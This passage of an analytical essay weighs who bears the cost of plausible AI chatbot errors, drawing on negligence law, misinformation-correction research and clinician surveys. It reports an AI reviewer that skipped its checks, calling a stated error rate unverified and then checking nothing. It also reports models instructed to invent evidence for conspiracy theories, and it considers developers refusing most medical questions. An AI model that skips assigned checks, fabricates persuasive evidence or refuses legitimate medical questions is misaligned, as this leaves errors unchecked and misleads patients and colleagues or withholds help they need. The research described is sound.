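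Market pressure is much weaker when the loss falls on someone who isn't a customer. David Bond could not cancel a Perplexity subscription in protest at the report on Joe Riley's cancer. An office worker who forwards unchecked AI reports may be delighted with a tool that saves an hour a day, even if colleagues spend two hours fixing the results. The employer pays for everyone's time and could still switch tools, but only after someone connects the colleagues' lost hours to the tool. If the reports go to another organisation, the employer doesn't bear that loss and has no such reason to switch unless the recipient complains.

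The market can even favour the wrong product. People complain about obvious errors straight away to whoever sent them, while plausible errors may cause trouble only after the sender has moved on. A sender who never checks the output can therefore think a tool that makes plausible errors is more reliable than one that makes the same number of obvious ones.

A better version of the market argument is that third parties benefit when other people demand fewer mistakes. The same model may write code for a bank and answer a patient's question about a blood test. If the developer reduces the model's mistakes to keep the bank as a customer, the patient and the patient's doctor benefit too. This happens to some extent, because a model trained to abstain when it is likely to be wrong can do so on many subjects. But it works best for mistakes that also affect paying customers. A bank has little reason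 to care whether the model overstates the chance of a pituitary tumour, and training a model to pass tests on code will not teach it much about when to send someone to a specialist.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Even if the cost is large and persistent, it may be the fault of people who pass on answers without reading them properly. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this kind of argument its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If a precaution takes one person an hour and another person a day, making the first responsible gives an incentive to the person who can do it in less time, and avoids having everyone take the same precaution.

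American courts use a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Courts use it to decide whether one person should have taken more care, while Calabresi's question is which of several people should take it.

The case for holding the user responsible is clearest when a lawyer files a brief. Suppose the brief cites 20 court decisions and opening each one takes three minutes, so the lawyer can confirm in an hour that they all exist. If there is a one in ten chance that the brief cites an invented case, and finding it later would take the court and the other side 20 hours, the expected loss from skipping the check is two hours. The check is therefore worth doing, and the lawyer has the training and the database to do it. If the lawyer skips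 it, the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff may each have to spend the same hour. Courts do punish lawyers for filing invented citations, and on this argument they are right to. But a fine does not by itself compensate the other side for its time, and it deters carelessness only if someone finds the errors.

An employee who sends a colleague an AI-written report is usually in a similar position. The sender knows what the report is for and which files the AI used, so checking a doubtful figure may take a minute, while the recipient first has to work out where the figure came from. This supports the Microsoft staff's objection to doing their co-workers' checking.

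But the employer may be able to prevent more of these errors, and at a lower cost. If an employee must produce ten reports a day and has no time to read them, a manager can ask for five instead. Employers also choose the tool and tell staff how much to trust it.

Information about error rates can matter a great deal, at least to AI reviewers. In an experiment, Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs against company accounts. Another AI had drafted the briefs, and 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it often skipped the check, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. People may respond differently, but the result gives reason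 to doubt that a general warning about AI mistakes is enough to shift responsibility onto the user.

Holding users responsible for catching errors is hardest to justify when the user is a patient. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a patient who reads that a hormone imbalance probably means a tumour often has no way to judge whether that is true. The lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study did not recognise inaccurate medical answers, and neither did Joe Riley, despite his scientific training. Blaming patients for missing such errors gives them an incentive to do something they cannot do.

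Patients can take the easy precaution of asking a clinician before acting on what a chatbot tells them, as Mollie Kerr did. It seems fair to expect this of anyone who can see a doctor in time. But the check takes up the doctor's time, so part of the burden still falls on someone else even when the patient behaves responsibly. This may still be the best arrangement, since a doctor can sometimes dismiss in two minutes a worry that a patient could not settle in a week.

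Unlike a patient or doctor, the developer can correct an error for everyone at once. If a company spent 10,000 hours making its chatbot better at asking for missing symptoms and admitting doubt, that would come to 3.6 seconds per conversation over ten million health conversations. Any patient or doctor would need far longer to compensate for a chatbot without those improvements. The developer can therefore probably prevent errors that recur across many patients with the least effort. The patient's own doctor is better placed to prevent errors that depend on a detail in one person's medical history, which the chatbot may never have seen.

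If developers had to pay for all the harm from wrong medical answers, their safest policy might be to refuse most medical questions, because they do not collect the full value of the right answers. Refusing would spare some doctors an argument and some patients a needless scan, but it would also have left Elliot Royce without the advice that led him to push for the test that found his blocked artery.

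## Whether a correction undoes a wrong answer

Whoever should be responsible for correcting a plausible error, the effort required depends on how well corrections work. Psychologists began testing this long before chatbots existed, and found that a correction usually changes people's minds only partly. Even people who remember that a claim is false may go on reasoning from it, which is called the continued influence effect. A doctor may therefore need more than one sentence to deal with a chatbot's mistake.

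### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan published the best-known demonstration in 1994. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe that experiment and their own attempt to repeat it. In the original, American psychology students read a series of messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire at their own pace. They learned that the fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet's wiring. Some then read that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, which made the fire look like the result of carelessness. Several messages later, a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty. The control group read that the closet was empty without having read about paint or gas.

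The students then answered open questions, some about what they remembered of the story and others about why things happened, such as why the fire spread so quickly. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. But the students who had read about the paint and gas were much more likely to use them in their explanations, even though they had also read that the closet was empty. The effect size was d = 1.52, where d is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group.

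Laurent and colleagues found a smaller effect when 44 French speakers read the story online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. Someone guessing would give that answer about 15 of the 60 points. The control group gave it 15.8 on average and the misled group 21.7, a difference of d = 0.69. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

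Connor Desai and Reimers had got a different result after telling the control group that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. The two groups then mentioned the paint and gas equally often. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that merely hearing of the materials had influenced the control group too. Laurent and colleagues object that people may think of flammable materials anyway when they read about a fire, or that the correction may simply have worked. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, correcting a chatbot's error could itself influence people, because the correction usually has to mention the error. For example, a doctor can hardly tell a patient she has no tumour without mentioning one.

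In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert reported that people kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause for what happened in a story, but not when the story mentioned the same information only in passing. A chatbot's diagnosis usually supplies a cause, since its purpose is to explain the symptoms.

### Why people use a claim they know is false

One explanation, set out by Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) in *Did he or didn't he?*, is that people fail to update their mental model of what happened. They build this model as they read, and a retraction that removes the cause leaves a gap in it. Gaps are uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one. In several experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when people also learned what did cause the fire, such as arson, which supports this explanation. Mollie Kerr's case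 fits too, since she went back to ChatGPT after her scan ruled out a tumour without explaining her hormones.

Mickelberg and colleagues' own results were more mixed. Their participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One made a damning accusation, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later message withdrew it. In two of three experiments, participants judged John as if they had never read the accusation, but in the remaining one it still counted against him. The researchers had included a detail that the accusation would explain, such as a visit by John and his wife to a marriage therapist, so withdrawing the accusation should have left that detail unexplained. But participants only had to judge John's character, which they could do without explaining the visit.

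A second explanation is that people store both the false claim and the correction but do not always retrieve both. A question about the fire brings the paint and gas to mind automatically, whereas remembering that the closet was empty takes effort, which someone who is tired or in a hurry may not make. If so, a patient could fully accept the doctor's correction and still think of a tumour first when the next headache comes.

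Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that false information keeps its influence even when people remember the retraction well. Some researchers therefore think people reason their way back to it. *To be continued*, a preprint, tests this against the memory-based explanations in six experiments with 1,446 participants. Participants often relied on the false information even when they recognised it as misleading, and those who used it knowingly relied on it more overall. When asked why, they said it was relevant and explained things well. After a debriefing, reliance on the false information fell most among those who had identified it as misleading.

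These results are good evidence that people sometimes use a false claim even though they remember the correction, but weaker evidence about why. People can invent reasons for their answers after the fact, and someone who has to explain a fictional fire may feel free to use any detail in the text. A patient deciding about chemotherapy has much more reason to leave out a detail she knows to be false.

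The explanations also suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap, the corrector has to supply the true cause. If the problem is retrieval, a reminder may help more than a longer explanation. If people keep a false claim because it explains so much, they need an alternative that explains as much, and providing one may take a specialist.

### How much of the error survives

Researchers disagree about how much a typical correction achieves, partly over what to measure. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how likely a false claim is to be true. Those who have never seen the claim rate it 30 on average, those who have read it rate it 70, and those who have read both the claim and a correction rate it 45. The correction effect is the drop from 70 to 45, or 25 points. The persistence effect is the remaining 15-point gap between the corrected group and people who never saw the claim.

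*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of experiments with 6,878 participants, found large effects both for correction (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, depending on the analysis) and for persistence of the false belief after correction (0.75 to 1.06). The false belief persisted more when participants had come up with their own reasons for it. A patient does much the same when she spends an evening matching her symptoms to a chatbot's diagnosis.

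Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, found far less persistence. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.1, which is between a seventh and a tenth of the 2017 figure. It was only just statistically significant.

Corrections also work better on some falsehoods than on others. Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and reduced belief when researchers had made up the false claim for the experiment, but 0.14 when the claim was already circulating. For health claims, the correlation was 0.27. A chatbot's error is often new to the reader, as an invented warehouse fire would be, and may then be fairly easy to correct. Joe Riley's belief was harder to correct, perhaps because it agreed with his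 misgivings about hospitals.

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported the most pessimistic result in a 2023 meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science. They concluded that the corrections were, on average, not successful. They counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, and the average effect, after they fixed some coding errors, was 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26).

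In the example with the 0-to-100 scale, that method averages +25 and −15 to get 5 points for a correction that removed 25 of the 40 points the false claim had added. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, compares this to a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five succeeded by five pounds and fell short by five, but nobody would average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the effects in Chan and Albarracín's data, he found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39.

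Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35% of the papers citing it had used it as evidence that corrections of scientific falsehoods do little or nothing. In their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 papers and counted only six that did so, or about 12%. They wrote that they had never suggested corrections have no effect, and gave the correction effect on its own as 0.39. (Simmons's figure is higher because he used a different statistical model.)

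Chan and Albarracín combined the correction and persistence effects partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both, so a combined figure let them use more of the data to study what makes corrections work better. They also saw signs of publication bias in both directions, and the combined results looked more balanced. Researchers who study correction seemed to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little persisted.

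The critics have the stronger argument about the headline. By Chan and Albarracín's own definition, a combined effect of zero means that corrections achieve as much as they leave undone, which is far from failure. Combining the results also doesn't remove either bias. If one set of published effects is too high and the other too negative, their average can look balanced and still be irrelevant to what most readers wanted to know. But the reply raises a real problem for the optimists, since missing failures would make the correction effect of 0.39 too high.

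| Meta-analysis | Correction effect (d) | Persistence effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | about 0.75 | |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020 | | about 0.1 |
| Chan and Albarracín's 2023 data, science only | 0.39 or 0.48 | 0.39 |

Simmons would object to the whole table. He argues that averaging experiments that tested very different things produces a number with no clear meaning, and he tells readers not to cite even the separate figures from his own reanalysis. The wide spread in the table supports his argument. It seems safe to conclude that corrections usually reduce the effect of an error but often don't remove it completely. These averages don't seem reliable enough to predict what will happen when a doctor contradicts a chatbot.

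### Retractions and refutations

Some of the spread probably comes from differences between the corrections. A retraction only states that a claim is false, as the police message about the closet did. A refutation also explains why it is false and gives the true account, for example that the closet was empty and an arsonist started the fire. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews research in which refutations worked better than simple retractions, and long refutations worked better than one-sentence ones. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that it is largely ineffective to say only that something is false or to explain briefly.

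Her own team's results complicate that advice. Chan and colleagues found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but, to their surprise, also with larger persistence effects. Researchers may write longer corrections for more convincing falsehoods, or the detail may give people more occasions to think about the false claim. A correlation across studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

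A correction's presentation seems to matter less than its content. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments and reached the conclusion in their title, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also reports that polite and rude corrections worked equally well, and that it made no difference whether a correction seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. It does recommend giving detailed reasons.

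This standard is hard to meet in medicine. Anyone who knows the result of Kerr's scan can issue the retraction, but a full refutation would require explaining what is wrong with her hormones, which her doctors do not know. A chatbot's wrong answer can be more complete than the best correct answer available.

### An AI-written article about taxes

Most of this research used falsehoods that people had written. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with text from ChatGPT. In the first, 603 American adults read either a harmless article about a radio host or a one-sided, 529-word case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory.

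The misleading article shifted readers' opinions about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a fictional man called Alex Kennedy. Some readers first saw a 174-word passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims. They trusted AI less in general, but agreed with the article's conclusions just as much. Other readers finished the article and then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which tells users that it can make mistakes and to check important information. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on their trust or reasoning. Companies that rely on such a notice to make users responsible for errors should not expect it to help users resist them.

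The second experiment, with 620 people, added a refutation. This time ChatGPT supplied seven misleading arguments, including invented experts and statistics, and the control group read only a short neutral introduction to economics. After the article, some readers saw a 77-word refutation stating that fact-checkers had found the evidence largely incorrect and summarising the main criticisms of the theory. Others read a longer warning about AI before the article, and another group got both.

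Spearing and colleagues report separate statistical tests for each comparison. If the groups were equal in size, as they nearly were, those tests imply the following:

| What readers received | Share of the article's effect removed |
|---|---|
| Warning about AI beforehand | 30%, which could be chance |
| Refutation afterwards | 43% |
| Both | 76% |

Only the readers who got both the warning and the refutation did not differ detectably from people who had never seen the article. About a quarter of the article's effect still seems to remain in that group, and the experiment was too small to show whether that quarter is real, so the researchers' claim that the combination eliminated the article's influence is a little strong. Their Bayesian analysis found the data only about twice as likely if no effect remained as if some did. Only the refutation had a statistically significant effect on its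 own, but it did not clearly beat the warning in a direct comparison.

There are other reasons not to read the percentages too literally. The refutation did not answer the seven arguments one by one, so a fuller version might have worked better. Participants were judging an economic theory, and some presumably agreed with statements about tax cuts for reasons unrelated to the article. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to mislead, then edited its text and chose its most persuasive arguments, whereas an ordinary plausible error is accidental.

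### Conspiracy theories and a second conversation

A larger set of experiments gave a much more hopeful result. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with an AI model that was instructed to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence.

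In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The researchers then corrected everyone the AI had misled. These participants confirmed that they understood a notice saying the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then had a second conversation with a fresh copy of the model, which had the earlier transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In a second study with ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

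Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. That is true relative to where people started, but their belief fell less than it did among people who heard only the case against their theory. In the first study, people who heard only the case against it ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended 5.8 points below, a difference of about six points. In the second study the difference was nearly ten. Some of the false belief may therefore have persisted, masked by the new reasons the correction gave people to doubt the theory. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions. A proper test would give the same corrective conversation to people whom no AI had misled.

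The experiments on taxes and conspiracies differ in several other ways that could explain the results:

| | Spearing and colleagues | Costello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of correction | 77 words | A written notice, then a whole conversation |
| Personalisation | The same text for everyone | Rebuts the false claims each person heard |
| Timing | Straight after the article | Straight after the first conversation |
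| Outcome | Agreement with seven related statements, about a minute later | Belief in the theory itself, straight after |
| Compared with | People who never read the article | The same people before they were misled |

Personalisation seems the most likely reason for the stronger effect, because participants could ask about any evidence they still found convincing, which readers of the 77 words could not do. The outcome measures also matter. Asking about the theory itself is more like asking whether the closet was empty than why the fire spread, and the continued influence effect appears mainly with the second kind of question. Participants who had just confirmed that an AI probably lied to them also had an obvious reason to lower their rating when the slider reappeared. Costello and colleagues had good ethical grounds for correcting every misled participant, but this left no uncorrected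 group for comparison.

Their corrector also had an easier job because much of what the first AI had made up was plainly false. In a third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, although fact-checking rated only 5.9% of its claims as false. The model did this partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A corrector who goes through such an argument claim by claim will find little to rebut. David Bond had a similar problem with Joe Riley's report, and could answer it only because he knew what the cited studies were about.

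### Two weeks later

Neither team tested whether its correction lasted. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* that people update their beliefs extremely well at first but rarely sustain the change. As the title suggests, those who forget the correction are the most likely to slip back. The memory and reasoning explanations therefore seem less opposed. Reasoning may explain why misinformation still has some influence minutes after a correction that people clearly remember, and forgetting may explain why more of that influence returns later.

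*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed a total of 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect disappeared within two weeks. Simple reminders meant to keep the correction in mind made the effect last significantly longer.

A correction's measured effect can fade because uncorrected people forget what they read, as well as because corrected people go back to believing the falsehood. Such forgetting would make a stray headline harmless, but a patient with a chronic illness can ask the chatbot the same question again each time her symptoms return. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people have met the false claim several times, when the correction comes after a delay, and when the claim came from a source they considered credible. All three can apply to someone who has consulted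 a trusted chatbot every evening for the two weeks before an appointment.

### What this adds to the bill

The formula for the expected cost of an answer treated a caught error as finished once someone had repaired it. If a person already believed the error, some of the later loss may remain. With q for the share that remains, the formula becomes:

C = c + e[d(r + q·h) + (1 − d)h]

In the earlier example, Model B made five errors in 100 answers, checkers caught four, and a missed error took 120 minutes of somebody's time. Suppose people had already believed the four caught errors, and a quarter of the loss remained after each correction (q = 0.25). This adds 4 × 0.25 × 120 = 120 minutes, as much as missing another error. If a colleague catches the mistake before anyone relies on it, q is zero and the total stays the same.

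The psychology experiments cannot supply a value for q, because they measure beliefs and q depends on consequences. A patient who still half suspects a tumour may take the right medicine anyway, in which case q is close to zero, or the suspicion may lead her to ask for another scan. Persistence of 0.4 standard deviations on a questionnaire is compatible with either outcome.

The repair time, r, also depends on what kind of correction people need. A retraction takes seconds. Spearing and colleagues' refutation is 77 words long and would take about half a minute to say. But someone has to know enough to write it, and it removed less than half of the effect. Robert Wachter's accounts of ten-minute discussions suggest that answering a patient's objections takes longer. If the explanation's effect fades in a fortnight, someone also has to repeat it.

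AI could take over much of this work. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o did the correcting, and it can answer every objection at any hour without making the next patient wait. The chatbot that made the mistake may even be a good choice to correct it, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim. The cost of persuasion would then shift from the doctor to the company running the chatbot, and would probably fall to a few cents.

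But the AI corrector in those experiments was told to find the false claims and was given the first model's instructions, including the permission to invent evidence, so it did not have to discover that anything was wrong. A chatbot that has made an unintended mistake gets no such hint, and may defend its answer when the patient asks again. For now, it is probably more realistic for a clinician to identify the error and state the correct answer, and for an AI to explain it, take questions and send a reminder two weeks later. That would save the clinician time on r but not much on c.

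A correction from a human or a machine also works only if the person listens. Participants in these experiments saw the correction because the researchers showed it to them, but Joe Riley, for one, never responded to the experts' answers.

### A trial with clinicians

No experiment described so far has tested a clinician correcting a chatbot's honest mistake. A useful one would have volunteers ask a chatbot about a harmless health question and then see a clinician. The topic has to be harmless because some participants would receive a plausible wrong answer and keep it until the end of the study. The researchers would assign people at random to five groups:

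| Chatbot's answer | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Right | The clinician gives a full explanation |
| Wrong | No correction until the study ends |
| Wrong | The clinician says that it is wrong |
| Wrong | The clinician says that it is wrong, explains why and gives the right answer |
| Wrong | The clinician says that it is wrong, and an AI explains why and gives the right answer |

Half of each corrected group would get a reminder after a week. The people who received the right answer would hear the same explanation as those who did not, so that the correction is judged against a baseline that includes the explanation's effect.

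The researchers should measure beliefs immediately after the appointment, then at two weeks and three months. As in the warehouse experiment, they should also ask questions that require people to use their beliefs, such as what they would advise a friend with the same complaint. They should record all the time the clinician spends, including on follow-up calls. With about 250 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between any two groups. Testing the reminders with the same precision would require twice as many people in the corrected groups.

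If a plain statement from a clinician works as well as an explanation after two weeks, persuasion adds little to the clinician's work and the laboratory findings exaggerate the problem. If people need the explanation but do equally well when it comes from an AI, clinicians can leave most of the persuading to software. The external-cost argument would gain the most if only the clinician's own explanation worked and its effect wore off without a reminder, because the clinician would then have to spend time on each such error at least twice.

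## Whether patients who bring chatbot advice take more of a clinician's time

Researchers use the term "AI-informed patients" for people who ask a chatbot about their health before or between visits to a clinician. How much of a clinician's day these patients take up depends first on how many there are. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. 29% of adults had asked about their physical health, and 58% of that group, or about 17% of all adults, later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

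Some of these people are trying to decide whether they need a doctor. Others, like Mollie Kerr, already have a test result and nobody to explain it. Among those who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. In a June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

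These polls count people who use chatbots, but a clinic would need to know how many visits involve chatbot advice. Someone who asked a chatbot one question last spring may have seen a doctor five times since about something else. Patients also don't always mention the chatbot, so a clinician may spend time on its advice without knowing where it came from.

### How the advice goes wrong

Patients' beliefs after talking to a chatbot can be quite different from the information the chatbot is able to provide. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these at home. Doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose the level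 of care they thought was right, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

Three groups could talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with one model per group. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

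People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Across all four groups, 43% of answers gave the right next step, and the chatbot users did no better than the control group. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario without participants, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right next step 56.3% of the time.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right next step when tested alone |
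|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The middle column shows two separate losses. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points because the chatbot never mentioned one in conversation, and by at least another 34 points because participants left it out of their own answers. So in at least half the cases where a chatbot user failed to name a relevant condition, the chatbot had already mentioned one.

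The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

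Some errors came from the model itself. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with real people, predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions matched to a scenario, while people using those models scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard.

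The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the three models are now old. A newer model may ask more follow-up questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will improve users' results, since the three they tested already had most of the medical knowledge needed.

A chatbot's effect on a clinician's workload has to be judged against the control group, who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of them succeeded. The rest would also have arrived at the surgery without a relevant condition in mind. On these figures, the old chatbots left about 13 more people in every 100 with the wrong idea, and a doctor would have had to correct the other 50 or so anyway. InSight+'s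 *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026) points out that general practitioners have been doing that for years with patients who consult "Dr Google".

### What clinicians report

Most clinicians who have answered surveys think that AI-informed patients take longer. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) reports an online survey of 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 262 of whom had met such a patient in the past six months. Of those 262, 79.4% agreed that they spend more time when patients present information from AI tools, and only nine disagreed. A smaller majority, 65.7%, agreed that patients' use of AI makes their clinical decisions more challenging.

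That result is lopsided, but it doesn't show how much longer the visits were, because the questionnaire didn't measure minutes. A physician who spends an extra 30 seconds could agree as readily as one who spends an extra 15 minutes. The questionnaire also covered all information from AI, right or wrong, so some of the extra time may have gone to useful conversations that patients would not otherwise have known how to start. Almalki and AlMubarak suggest that longer visits may be more productive when the physician can skip the basics.

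The sample has problems too. The researchers shared the link on WhatsApp, Telegram, LinkedIn and X and encouraged physicians to pass it on, so nobody knows how many saw it and didn't respond. Physicians with a strong opinion about AI-informed patients were probably more likely to answer.

Physicians can only report on the patients who tell them about the chatbot. A patient who disagrees with the doctor has a reason to bring it up. One who used it to organize her symptoms before the visit may never mention it, and the doctor will remember only an easy appointment. This would make AI-informed patients seem to take more time than they do. Undisclosed use can also make them seem to take less, if a doctor spends ten minutes on a stubborn worry without finding out that it came from a chatbot.

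Clinicians have misjudged consultation times before. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* reviews research on software that helps doctors assess risk during a visit. Clinicians commonly expect such software to make visits longer, but in one study of simulated consultations it did not. However, thirteen GPs who had said they were worried about time took an average of 15.45 minutes with the software and 13.53 without it. They may have correctly predicted the software's effect on their own consultations, or the worry itself may have slowed them down.

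The largest American survey of clinicians on this subject was commissioned by Zocdoc, a company that runs an online service for booking medical appointments. The survey company Censuswide questioned 1,000 US healthcare providers in February 2026. Zocdoc's original report, *The AI-Informed Patient*, reports that 83% have had to correct misinformation from AI. That figure does not distinguish providers who have done so once from those who do so daily.

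Zocdoc has described its finding about time in two ways. In the press release, it reports that 63% of providers say AI use adds time to appointments. In Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, the same 63% say that these patients need more time specifically to address misinformation. Only the second version is about time spent correcting errors.

Zocdoc, the survey's sponsor, makes its money from appointments, so it benefits if people believe that chatbot advice needs a doctor's attention. HealthExec's *More than 80% of clinicians have had to correct AI-supplied misinformation* also describes the company as having markedly increased its own use of AI. But many of the survey's results favor patients' use of AI. Of the same providers, 77% felt positively about patients using AI, 77% reported more thoughtful questions and 60% would rather patients used AI than Google.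 Many clinicians evidently welcome AI-informed patients even though they think these patients take longer.

### Correcting the advice and keeping the patient's trust

A clinician who dismisses a chatbot's answer in one sentence saves time but may lose the patient's confidence. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, summarises an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. Participants saw the doctor as lazier and more uncertain when an AI disagreed with it. Real patients may judge a doctor they have known for years less harshly.

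Korean psychiatrists describe something similar in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*. Some of their patients checked the psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot or asked for drugs it had recommended. Trust sometimes grew when the chatbot agreed with the psychiatrist, but disagreement could damage the relationship and make patients less willing to follow treatment. But one psychiatrist had a patient who regularly discussed concerns with an AI, then brought a summary of the conversations and asked for an opinion. The psychiatrist considered this an efficient use of limited clinic time.

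In psychiatry, correcting a chatbot's error can take a lot of explaining, because no scan or blood test will settle the diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, gives the example of a patient who says ChatGPT has diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist then has to explain how a diagnosis takes account of the patient's history, other illnesses and drug use before they can discuss whether the label fits.

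An answer can also be mostly true and still lead a patient to the wrong decision. Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, imagine a woman with a small breast cancer who arrives convinced that removing the whole breast (mastectomy) is safest, because a chatbot told her it offers the most protection. In long-term trials of suitable patients with early cancer, mastectomy did not improve overall survival compared with removing only the tumour and then giving radiotherapy. The operations do differ in other ways, such as the risk of the cancer returning in the same place, and some women have good reasons to prefer a mastectomy.

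The surgeon therefore can't just tell her that the chatbot was wrong. She may hold a false belief about survival, or she may know the facts and want to avoid radiotherapy. Sidiropoulou and colleagues call a false answer a model error. They use "pathway error" for an exchange that leads to an unsafe result, whether or not the answer was true. Fact-checking the chatbot's text would miss many pathway errors.

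They recommend that clinicians ask every patient, without judgement, whether they have consulted an AI, and then reconstruct what the patient understood and did as a result. The remaining steps are to classify the problem, check it and bring the patient back to a professional responsible for their care. The Oxford results support reconstructing what the patient understood, since a relevant condition was often somewhere in the chat. Nobody has yet shown that the routine prevents harm, and it would take time with every patient who reports consulting an AI.

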